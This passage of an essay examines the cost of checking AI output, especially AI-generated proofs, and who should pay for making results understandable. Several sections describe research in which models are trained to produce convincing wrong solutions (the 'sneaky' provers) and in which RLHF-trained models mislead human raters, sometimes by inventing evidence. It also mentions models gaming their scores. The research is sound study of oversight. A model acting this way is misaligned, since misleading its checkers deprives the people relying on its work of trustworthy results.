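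The five-hour figure is the least certain number, because nobody seems to have measured how much time tidying saves on a research proof. The formula also leaves out people who would give up on the untidy version but read the clear one, so it may understate the benefit. But as with the invented business report, the saving could disappear if smoother prose made readers miss more errors.

### Fewer errors or easier checking?

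A provider can help reviewers by making fewer errors or by making its errors easier to find. A simple model of checking in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets us compare the two. In it, a sensible reviewer keeps checking until another minute of her time is worth more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The chance that an error remains when she stops depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm a missed one does, but not on how many errors the AI made. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time, but just as many errors get through, unless it is so accurate that she can stop checking altogether.

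The table applies Lijo's formulas to a case where an error takes ten minutes to repair if she finds it and wastes ten hours if she doesn't.

| Invented figures | Checking time per draft | Drafts with a missed error | Total expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts have an error, which takes 5 minutes to find on average | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 14.4 minutes |
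| Errors take half as long to find | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% | 11.4 minutes |

In this model, making errors easier to find helps more than making fewer of them. The model assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and that her chance of finding a remaining error stays the same from minute to minute. When Lijo let that chance rise or fall as the reviewer searched, the share of missed errors no longer stayed constant. Still, the result is a good reason for providers not to judge their AI models by accuracy alone.

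### OpenAI's prover–verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, July 2024) showed that training can make a model's answers easier for people to check. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computing power.

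Training went in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trained in two roles, earning a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to fool it.

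In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. A verifier trained on errors like these can't succeed by accepting any solution that looks tidy.

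Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to be correct had started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from before the training. They judged the helpful solutions produced after the prover–verifier game about as accurately as the original ones, and faster than those from earlier rounds.

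But the game improved the prover's accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

Clearer output may not be worth a loss that large. Suppose a hurried checker misjudges 10% of the clear solutions and 20% of the unclear ones.

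| Per 100 problems (the checker's error rates are invented) | Trained only to be correct | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Correct solutions she accepts | 64 | 54 |
| Incorrect solutions she accepts | 4 | 4 |

The clear solutions leave her with ten fewer correct answers and just as many incorrect ones. They are better for her only if they save her enough time, or if she must be able to explain the answers to someone else.

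Some mathematicians would give up far more than this for answers they can trust. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) prefers an AI that writes ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, to one that writes 100 unverified papers a day. That means giving up more than 99.9% of the output. But someone who would do that to be certain the papers are correct might not give up nearly as much for better explanations.

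The experiment used only one set of easy problems, all with known answers, so it is weak evidence about research mathematics. Training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and solutions stayed hard to read when the two were the same size. The finding that people also struggled to spot the sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study of ten people. They judged solutions from successive rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

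### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was so high because the prover used the same text both to work out its answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and having another turn the result into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. The translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, so translation barely reduced accuracy. When Kim and Lee trained a single model to be both correct and checkable, it got only 22.3% right.

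That gap probably exaggerates the translator's advantage, because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They also used small, old models on grade-school problems and didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

A theorem with a Lean proof suits this approach well, because the theorem stays true even if a rewrite explains it poorly. OpenAI would have to pay for the extra computing but wouldn't have to accept a less capable prover.

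Deciding what to reward the translator for is harder. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward a model for being correct and for writing text that a second model can't tell from a person's. This made stories more varied and more human-like. In a simple test of whether models game their score instead of doing the task, the method almost eliminated gaming while keeping benchmark scores high. But many mathematicians write badly too, so a model that learned to imitate typical papers might still obscure the crucial step.

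Rewarding short answers could backfire. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak AI models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. The study used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens, but ranked seventh in how much it helped the weak models. OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much and ranked second.

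Roytburg and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be less helpful. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but second to last in helpfulness. The tendency was weak, though, since Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. The readers in these tests were small AI models, which probably tolerate repetition better than a tired mathematician does.

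### Shorter proofs for less than $3

Shortening Lean proofs is already cheap. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition to make 60 Lean proofs shorter and quicker for a computer to check, with AI spending limited to $3 per proof. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proposed new versions, and Lean tested each one. The system replaced its best proof so far only when a new version passed and scored higher.

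Over the 60 proofs, the system tested more than 13,000 versions, a little over half of which passed. It cut the length of the proofs by an average of 80.2% and the computing needed to check them by 83.4%. The average cost was $2.83 and the highest was $2.97. These figures don't include the substantial server capacity used to run Lean, which was 127 containers for more than four hours.

If a reader's time is worth $60 an hour, a $2.83 rewrite pays for itself by saving one reader three minutes. The price is per theorem, so shortening 1,000 lemmas would cost about $2,830, still less than a week of a specialist's time.

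But the competition didn't score readability. One of the system's methods is to replace the last several steps of an argument with a single call to an automated procedure, which can remove clutter but can also remove the step a reader wanted to see. This kind of shortening is much more useful to people who maintain Lean libraries than to people like Moshkovitz who are trying to read the papers. Lean can't measure readability, so adding it to the score would require a person, or a model trained to predict what people find clear, for each test.

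### Telling reviewers where to look

A reviewer can also save time if she knows which parts of an output are safe to skip. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether an account balances. When the AI gave only its answers, the reviewer had to check all of them because nothing indicated which were doubtful. When it also cited the passage behind each answer and stated how confident it was, she could check the least confident answers first and stop at a cutoff. With the cutoff chosen to keep the remaining errors below 1%, she had to check 49% of the answers.

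This could be enough to clear a backlog. If citations and stated confidence cut review time to 49% of its original length, the hypothetical team that had 60 hours a week for 100 hours of review would need only 49.

A real team might save less than this. The 100% figure for plain answers is true almost by definition, since Ahuja's reviewer had no other way to choose what to skip, but an experienced reviewer might already know which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. The 1% limit held in only 17 of 20 setups. Most of the documents were synthetic, and Ahuja calculated the share to review without timing any people.

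Stated confidence was also barely better than chance at separating true claims from false ones in summaries of long, real documents, one of the most relevant tasks. Fund fees are easier because each has a single right answer, and the AI can cite the sentence that gives it.

Having the AI check its own work cut the share that needed review slightly further, to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as plain answers, and the error limit held in 16 of 20 setups. Ahuja found no sign that self-checking made the answers more accurate. Citations and stated confidence seem to be the better choice, since they took only about a fifth longer than plain answers.

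### Could clear writing hide mistakes?

Clear writing can persuade people of things that aren't true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a common method that uses people's ratings to train models. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In one test, people accepted 65% of wrong answers about the stories, up from 41% before. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

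The trained model's programs were less readable, so the programming result doesn't show that clear writing fools people. The programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for and passed the simple tests that people tend to write. But on the stories, the model learned to argue well for wrong answers, sometimes by inventing evidence.

Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll casts doubt on the story results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, examined the study's code. It found that the program scoring the answers wasn't given the story, so it could reward answers for being plausibly argued but not for being true. The model in training was given so little of the story that in about 87% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer.

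They then gave both the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer raised its score by arguing well for wrong answers. They reran only one of the study's three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They still accept that training for human approval can teach models to mislead, but think Wen and colleagues greatly overestimated this effect in the study.

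Two experiments from 2026 suggest that AI explanations are better at getting people to accept right answers than at helping them reject wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of them wrong. Each person got the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs or an AI-written explanation. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the whole article, while people with the explanations caught fewer errors.

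The explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify the answer whether or not it was right. Asking the model to look for faults in the answer might have worked better. But providers rarely do this unless a customer asks, so the experiment may be close to what most people see.

In the other experiment, from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

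These are good reasons not to train models to write text that people like or approve of. They are weaker reasons against legibility, because an argument can be pleasant to read even when its mistakes are hard to find. A provider could plant errors in a sample of outputs, ask people to find them, and count a new style as clearer only if people found more of them or found them faster. It could also put the source next to each claim, which seems to have saved time for participants in Irons and colleagues' study without making them less accurate.

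### What happens when reviewers expect few errors?

A reviewer may stop looking for errors if she believes they are rare. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs that another AI had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the correct value of any figure. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours.

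In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked every figure and missed nothing. When he told it that only 3% had errors, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false reassurance saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes.

Warning the reviewer hardly helped. When Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified, it often noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing. Requiring it to look things up might work better. In a separate test on drafts that all contained an error, a reviewer limited to one lookup caught 32% of the errors, and one limited to three caught 48%.

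People might behave differently from an AI reviewer, because they get bored and suspicious. An AI reviewer with prices in its instructions may simply use them to calculate whether to check, and at a true error rate of 3%, checking nothing would have been cheaper.

The briefs were equally clear in both conditions, so the test isn't direct evidence against clear writing. But polished prose might have the same effect as a false error rate if readers take it as a sign that the work is reliable. Confidence scores like those in Ahuja's study could also have this effect if they were too high. A provider that makes its output easier to read should therefore also publish realistic error rates for the kind of work the customer is buying.

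### Can readers' own AI do the explaining?

A provider might say that it doesn't need to write clearly because readers can ask an AI whatever they want to know. This has advantages. An expert and a student need different explanations of the same proof, and no single paper can suit both. It also avoids spending money on explanations of papers that no one reads. And because models improve quickly, an explanation generated next year may be better than anything OpenAI could have published in October.

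If 50 readers each spend an hour getting an explanation, their time is worth $3,000 at $60 an hour, while tidying the paper once costs $500. They may also get 50 different explanations, and nobody else may ever notice a mistake in one of them. OpenAI could fix the errors in its October manuscripts for everyone by correcting the public copy.

Clearer papers would probably make readers' own AI more useful too. In the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, the weak models' success depended on whose reasoning they were given. If that also holds for papers, a reader with a cheap or free model would get better answers about a proof that spelled out its steps. So it makes sense for the provider to publish one reasonably clear version, and for readers to use AI for the questions it leaves open.

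### What if there is no short proof?

Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement about whole numbers, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any such statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement about whole numbers, so no program can calculate the limit either.

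An AI proof may still be longer than it needs to be. Rao and colleagues removed four fifths of a typical proof for less than $3, so the original versions were far from the minimum length. In practice, a provider can't know that a proof is as short as possible, but it can keep trying to shorten it until further attempts stop helping.

Even large cuts may leave a proof far too long to read. Shortening Anthropic's 17.4-million-line proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by 80% would still leave about 3.5 million lines. A 30-page guide to the main ideas, with each step linked to the part of the Lean proof that establishes it, would help far more people than shortening the proof.

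## Who should pay for making results understandable?

An expert might take several months to write a guide like that, probably unpaid or on a university salary meant for her own research, while the company that generated the proof paid nothing. The most detailed proposal for changing this comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Tim Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. After OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board, they set up AGMAI as an independent group instead. They take no payment for the work.

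### What the advisory group recommended

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details of most of them. The advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians how to release the results responsibly and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice, which it says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality could be less than half, and people who replied may feel more strongly than those who didn't.

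Under AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper yet, the lab has to do more.

AGMAI argues that labs should use models to revise a first draft before mathematicians see it, because models can already improve it a great deal with little effort. Each proof should become an ordinary mathematical paper with a friendly introduction, precise statements and no home-made terminology. The lab should also search the literature and cite whoever first had a related idea, even if its model found the idea independently. AGMAI accepts that models may do both jobs worse than a mathematician would, but argues that labs should still try.

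The lab should also publish what only it knows, including its prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the cost, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. Solving 372 problems out of 400 would be much stronger evidence of a model's ability than solving 372 out of 4,000.

Labs should help pay for the work of understanding their results, but they should not direct it. AGMAI proposes that existing nonprofits distribute the money, and that the amount depend on how important and complex the results are.

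### What OpenAI did

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper | Posted papers of uneven quality and promised better exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revisions |
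| Publish prompts, reasoning and cost for each result | Published prompts and reasoning for ten results, and an average computing time for all |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided them for 42% at first and promised more |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Reported about 4,000 attempts |
| Fund human understanding through nonprofits | Pledged $5 million through the Simons Foundation |
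| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued |

OpenAI did best on failures and funding. When it released ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. By October, OpenAI had given a figure for those failures.

OpenAI did worst on writing, and a week's notice only partly excuses that. If a model took as long to rewrite a proof as to find it, each rewrite would take about three hours, and OpenAI could have run hundreds at once. Mathematicians could not have checked all the rewrites in a week, but AGMAI had asked only for the best the models could do.

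The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI, a group whose first request the company had ignored. AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Hairer (2026), a member of AGMAI, had already warned in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that labs could ignore the group's advice and would try to use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to explain how to release results properly could hardly complain when labs did it badly. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that if companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them.

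### Fifteen million dollars for understanding

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers will apply to the foundation for support with workshops, conferences and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI had not yet given a date for its promised workshops.

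OpenAI had already promised to fund workshops when it released the papers, so criticism only partly explains its later pledge of $5m to a math foundation. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to that criticism.

OpenAI's $5 million is about an hour's revenue at its current pace of roughly $50 billion a year. It is also probably more than it cost to generate the October results, which Leech and colleagues estimate at about $4 million at most. If each of the 372 results needed 25 person-weeks of review, the rough upper estimate from the Yang–Mills case, and reviewers cost $100 an hour, reviewing them all would cost about $37 million. The $15 million would cover 40% of that.

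In practice the money will cover less, because it isn't reserved for the October results and workshops spend more on travel and rooms than on months of reading. Some of the support also isn't cash. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's share at $5 million in funds, computing and access to Claude. Computing that Anthropic values at its list price may cost it only about half as much to provide, and researchers who get used to Claude may later pay for it.

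Critics worry that labs could use such funding to steer mathematics. If the foundation chooses the projects, as AGMAI recommended, that prevents the most obvious abuse, a lab paying only for work that flatters it. But the labs still influence the field through the problems they give their models. If most new workshops are about results AI has produced, young mathematicians have a reason to move toward those subjects, even if no lab sees their applications.

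Public money would avoid this. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a meeting of around 60 researchers and policymakers, includes recommendations for governments as well as companies. Scientific American lists public funding as one of the main ways to put universities on a more equal footing with companies. Taxpayers would pay a cost that AI companies had created, but they would also share the benefits of understanding the results.

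### Release at once or tidy first?

AGMAI asks labs to release significant results as soon as possible, but also to tidy the papers first. These requests hardly conflict when a model can do the tidying in a few hours, but they conflict more when a lab waits for a Lean proof or for experts. AGMAI had already advised labs to publish without a Lean proof if waiting for one would cause an unacceptable delay.

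In late October AGMAI had to apply this to a real case. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its 27 October request for the immediate release of a result, which the post doesn't name but which was almost certainly the Yang–Mills proof. OpenAI had announced that proof the day before and given the files to the committee of five physicists, who were checking them before making them public. AGMAI wrote that understanding "should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, which was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

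The committee was still checking on 3 November, when Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones and hoped to release it the following week. On 25 November, they defended the wait. OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that credit for earlier work was missing.

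They still favoured a short, fixed delay, similar to the few days that arXiv moderators may hold a paper. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. They released all the remaining material that day, marked it as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew about.

The committee's checks were useful, but it could have made them after publication, with help from anyone who wanted to look. Delaying publication stops people from relying on a theorem that turns out to be weaker than announced, but a clear "unassessed" label also prevents much of this reliance, without giving a few experts a month's head start on everyone else.

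### Limits, fees and disclosure rules

Journals, conferences and software projects can protect their reviewers by limiting submissions. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is a small burden on arXiv but a large one on prolific authors, including careful ones. A group can get around the limit by having its members take turns submitting. OpenAI didn't need to get around it because it published on GitHub.

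A fee lets people submit as many papers as they are willing to pay for. The 2026 IJCAI conference, a large meeting on AI, set a fee of $100 per paper, waived it if none of the paper's authors had submitted another, and promised to spend the revenue on its reviewers. If three reviewers each spend four hours on a paper and their time is worth $60 an hour, the review costs $720, and the fee covers about a seventh of that. Research groups can avoid the fee by listing no author on more than one paper.

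A refundable deposit would cost people who submit unchecked work more. Suppose a journal takes $200 and returns it unless an editor decides that the paper wasn't worth reviewing. An author whose papers pass nine times in ten loses an average of $20 per paper, while someone who submits unread AI output that passes one time in ten loses $180. If the journal kept the forfeited deposits, it would gain from deciding that papers weren't worth reviewing, so the money should go to somebody else.

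None of this would deter a large company. If OpenAI had forfeited $200 on each of its 722 manuscripts, it would have lost only $144,400. A fee high enough to change OpenAI's behaviour would also keep out nearly every student.

AI companies also subsidise submissions. Before a Caltech event where participants would prompt AI models to solve open problems, *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected that Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying $2 million in AI credits, while other mathematicians would have to verify the results unpaid. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, the credits would pay for 2,000 to 20,000 attempts. The companies could have offered an equal amount to pay reviewers.

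Disclosure rules require less work from authors. Peter Woit of Columbia University proposed that mathematicians who use AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. Readers could then distinguish a proof produced by a single prompt from one that took months of human guidance. Some software projects have similar rules. In 2025, the project behind Ghostty, a program for typing commands into a computer, began requiring contributors to disclose AI help.

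A commenter on Woit (2026), *A Modest Proposal*, replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to reproduce their moments of inspiration. Woit answered that mathematicians need to know how people get results with AI tools so they can decide how to deal with those tools, and that reproducibility wasn't the point. Another commenter thought that mathematicians had no leverage to demand this information from AI companies. A disclosure rule would also be easy to break, because an author can leave out AI help and a reviewer usually can't prove it.

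A project can instead accept more work by dropping human review. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the Lean Pool library relies on automatic checks and the judgement of AI models where Mathlib relies on people. Lean Pool has collected 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of Lean. Contributors can add their proofs without taking up reviewers' time, but anyone who later wants to understand or reuse a proof has to do the extra work.

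### Paying only for accepted work

Customers who pay only for accepted work, as Intercom's do, still have to find out for themselves which attempts failed, and charging by the character wouldn't change that.

Paying only for valid results can go badly when submitting is free, as it did for curl. The project used to pay rewards for confirmed security flaws and nothing for other reports. It ended the rewards in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Stenberg said that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability. If each report takes an hour to check and a maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour, finding one real flaw takes more than $1,200 worth of that time, while the people who send invalid reports lose almost nothing.

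A contract could compensate the customer for reviewing failed work by making the provider pay a set amount for each rejected attempt, say $100 for an hour of review. The customer could then cheat by rejecting good work and using it anyway. To prevent this for a theorem, a trusted third party could check the proof in Lean before the customer sees it. An explanation is harder to sell this way because the customer has to read it to judge it, and once she has understood it, she has less reason to admit that it was good.

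### Making providers liable for errors

Liability was the most effective protection in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets. Its effect on legibility depends on who reviews the work. In the earlier invented example of a business report, 9% of unread reports contain an error, and a missed error costs the customer $5,000. If the provider has to compensate the customer in full, the customer has no reason to review the report, and the provider expects to pay $450 per report.

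The provider could hire the reviewer itself. Reviewing the hard version costs $300 but reduces the expected compensation by only $200, so it isn't worth doing. Reviewing the clear version costs $100 and reduces the expected compensation by the same $200. A liable provider would therefore gain $100 per report by writing clearly and checking its own work. It would have to charge at least $352 for a report that now costs $2. At $352, a customer who currently pays $2 and reviews the hard version herself, at a full cost of $552, would still be better off.

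Providers could avoid liability by refusing risky work, or by adding so many warnings that almost no statement counted as an error. Those warnings would make the output take longer to read. Courts would also have to decide whether the report or the customer's decision caused a loss.

A revised European Union directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI. It covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company that loses money because of a wrong report can't claim under it.

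Liability for errors also doesn't cover work that is correct but unreadable. The Unique Games theorem had a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz would have had no claim against OpenAI for the hours she lost.

### Scoring models on legibility

Buyers can look up a model's accuracy and its price per token, but not how long people need to check its work. A benchmark could measure this by having experts check outputs from different models, some with planted errors, and recording how many errors they find and how long they take.

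Nobody seems to run a public benchmark of this sort with human readers. Roytburg and colleagues' ranking of 12 models is the closest attempt, but it used weaker AI models as readers. If ten specialists spent five hours on each of 20 papers, testing one model would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. A tenth of OpenAI's $5 million would pay for testing five models. Providers replace their models every few months, so someone would have to keep paying for new tests.

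Providers would try to raise their scores, sometimes in ways that don't help customers. A model could learn to write clearly only on tasks that resemble the test. If an AI judged the writing, providers could train their models to write in whatever way that judge scored highly. Using new papers and planted errors in the test would make both harder. Even so, a score would reward clear writing directly, unlike fees or liability for errors.

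### Do AI companies owe readers anything?

OpenAI released its October results for free, and nobody has to read them. A mathematician who posts a badly written paper doesn't pay his readers either. Michael Bussmann, another commenter on Woit's post, asks why people demand more of a language model than of other people. He argues that if a paper cites earlier work and proves every step, its author can say the idea came to him in the shower. He concedes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper fell short of that standard.

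The comparison leaves out how much one company can publish. A person who writes obscure papers can produce only a few a year, while OpenAI posted 722 in a day. Some researchers also can't ignore them. A doctoral student working on one of the 372 problems has to read OpenAI's solution to find out how much of her thesis is still original.

It makes sense to give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. That is plainly the lab for a first rewrite, a literature search and a record of the prompts, all of which would cost it little. But the lab can't deeply understand a proof for other people. It can contribute money, though how much is open to argument. If it had to pay too much, a lab might stop publishing its results, and students would go on working on problems that its models had already solved.

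Some mathematicians expect the work of explaining results to benefit their profession. Terence Tao argues this in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (September 2026). Daniel Litt is also hopeful. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that in five years he expects to be doing the best work of his life, because he will have such good tools.

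They may be right about the work, but people won't necessarily be paid to write explanations just because explanations are needed. As Cohn and Bessis both complain, mathematicians get little credit for making someone else's theorem understandable, so a young mathematician who spends a year on it may not get her next job. Universities could change this without money from AI companies by counting good explanations of AI proofs toward hiring and promotion.
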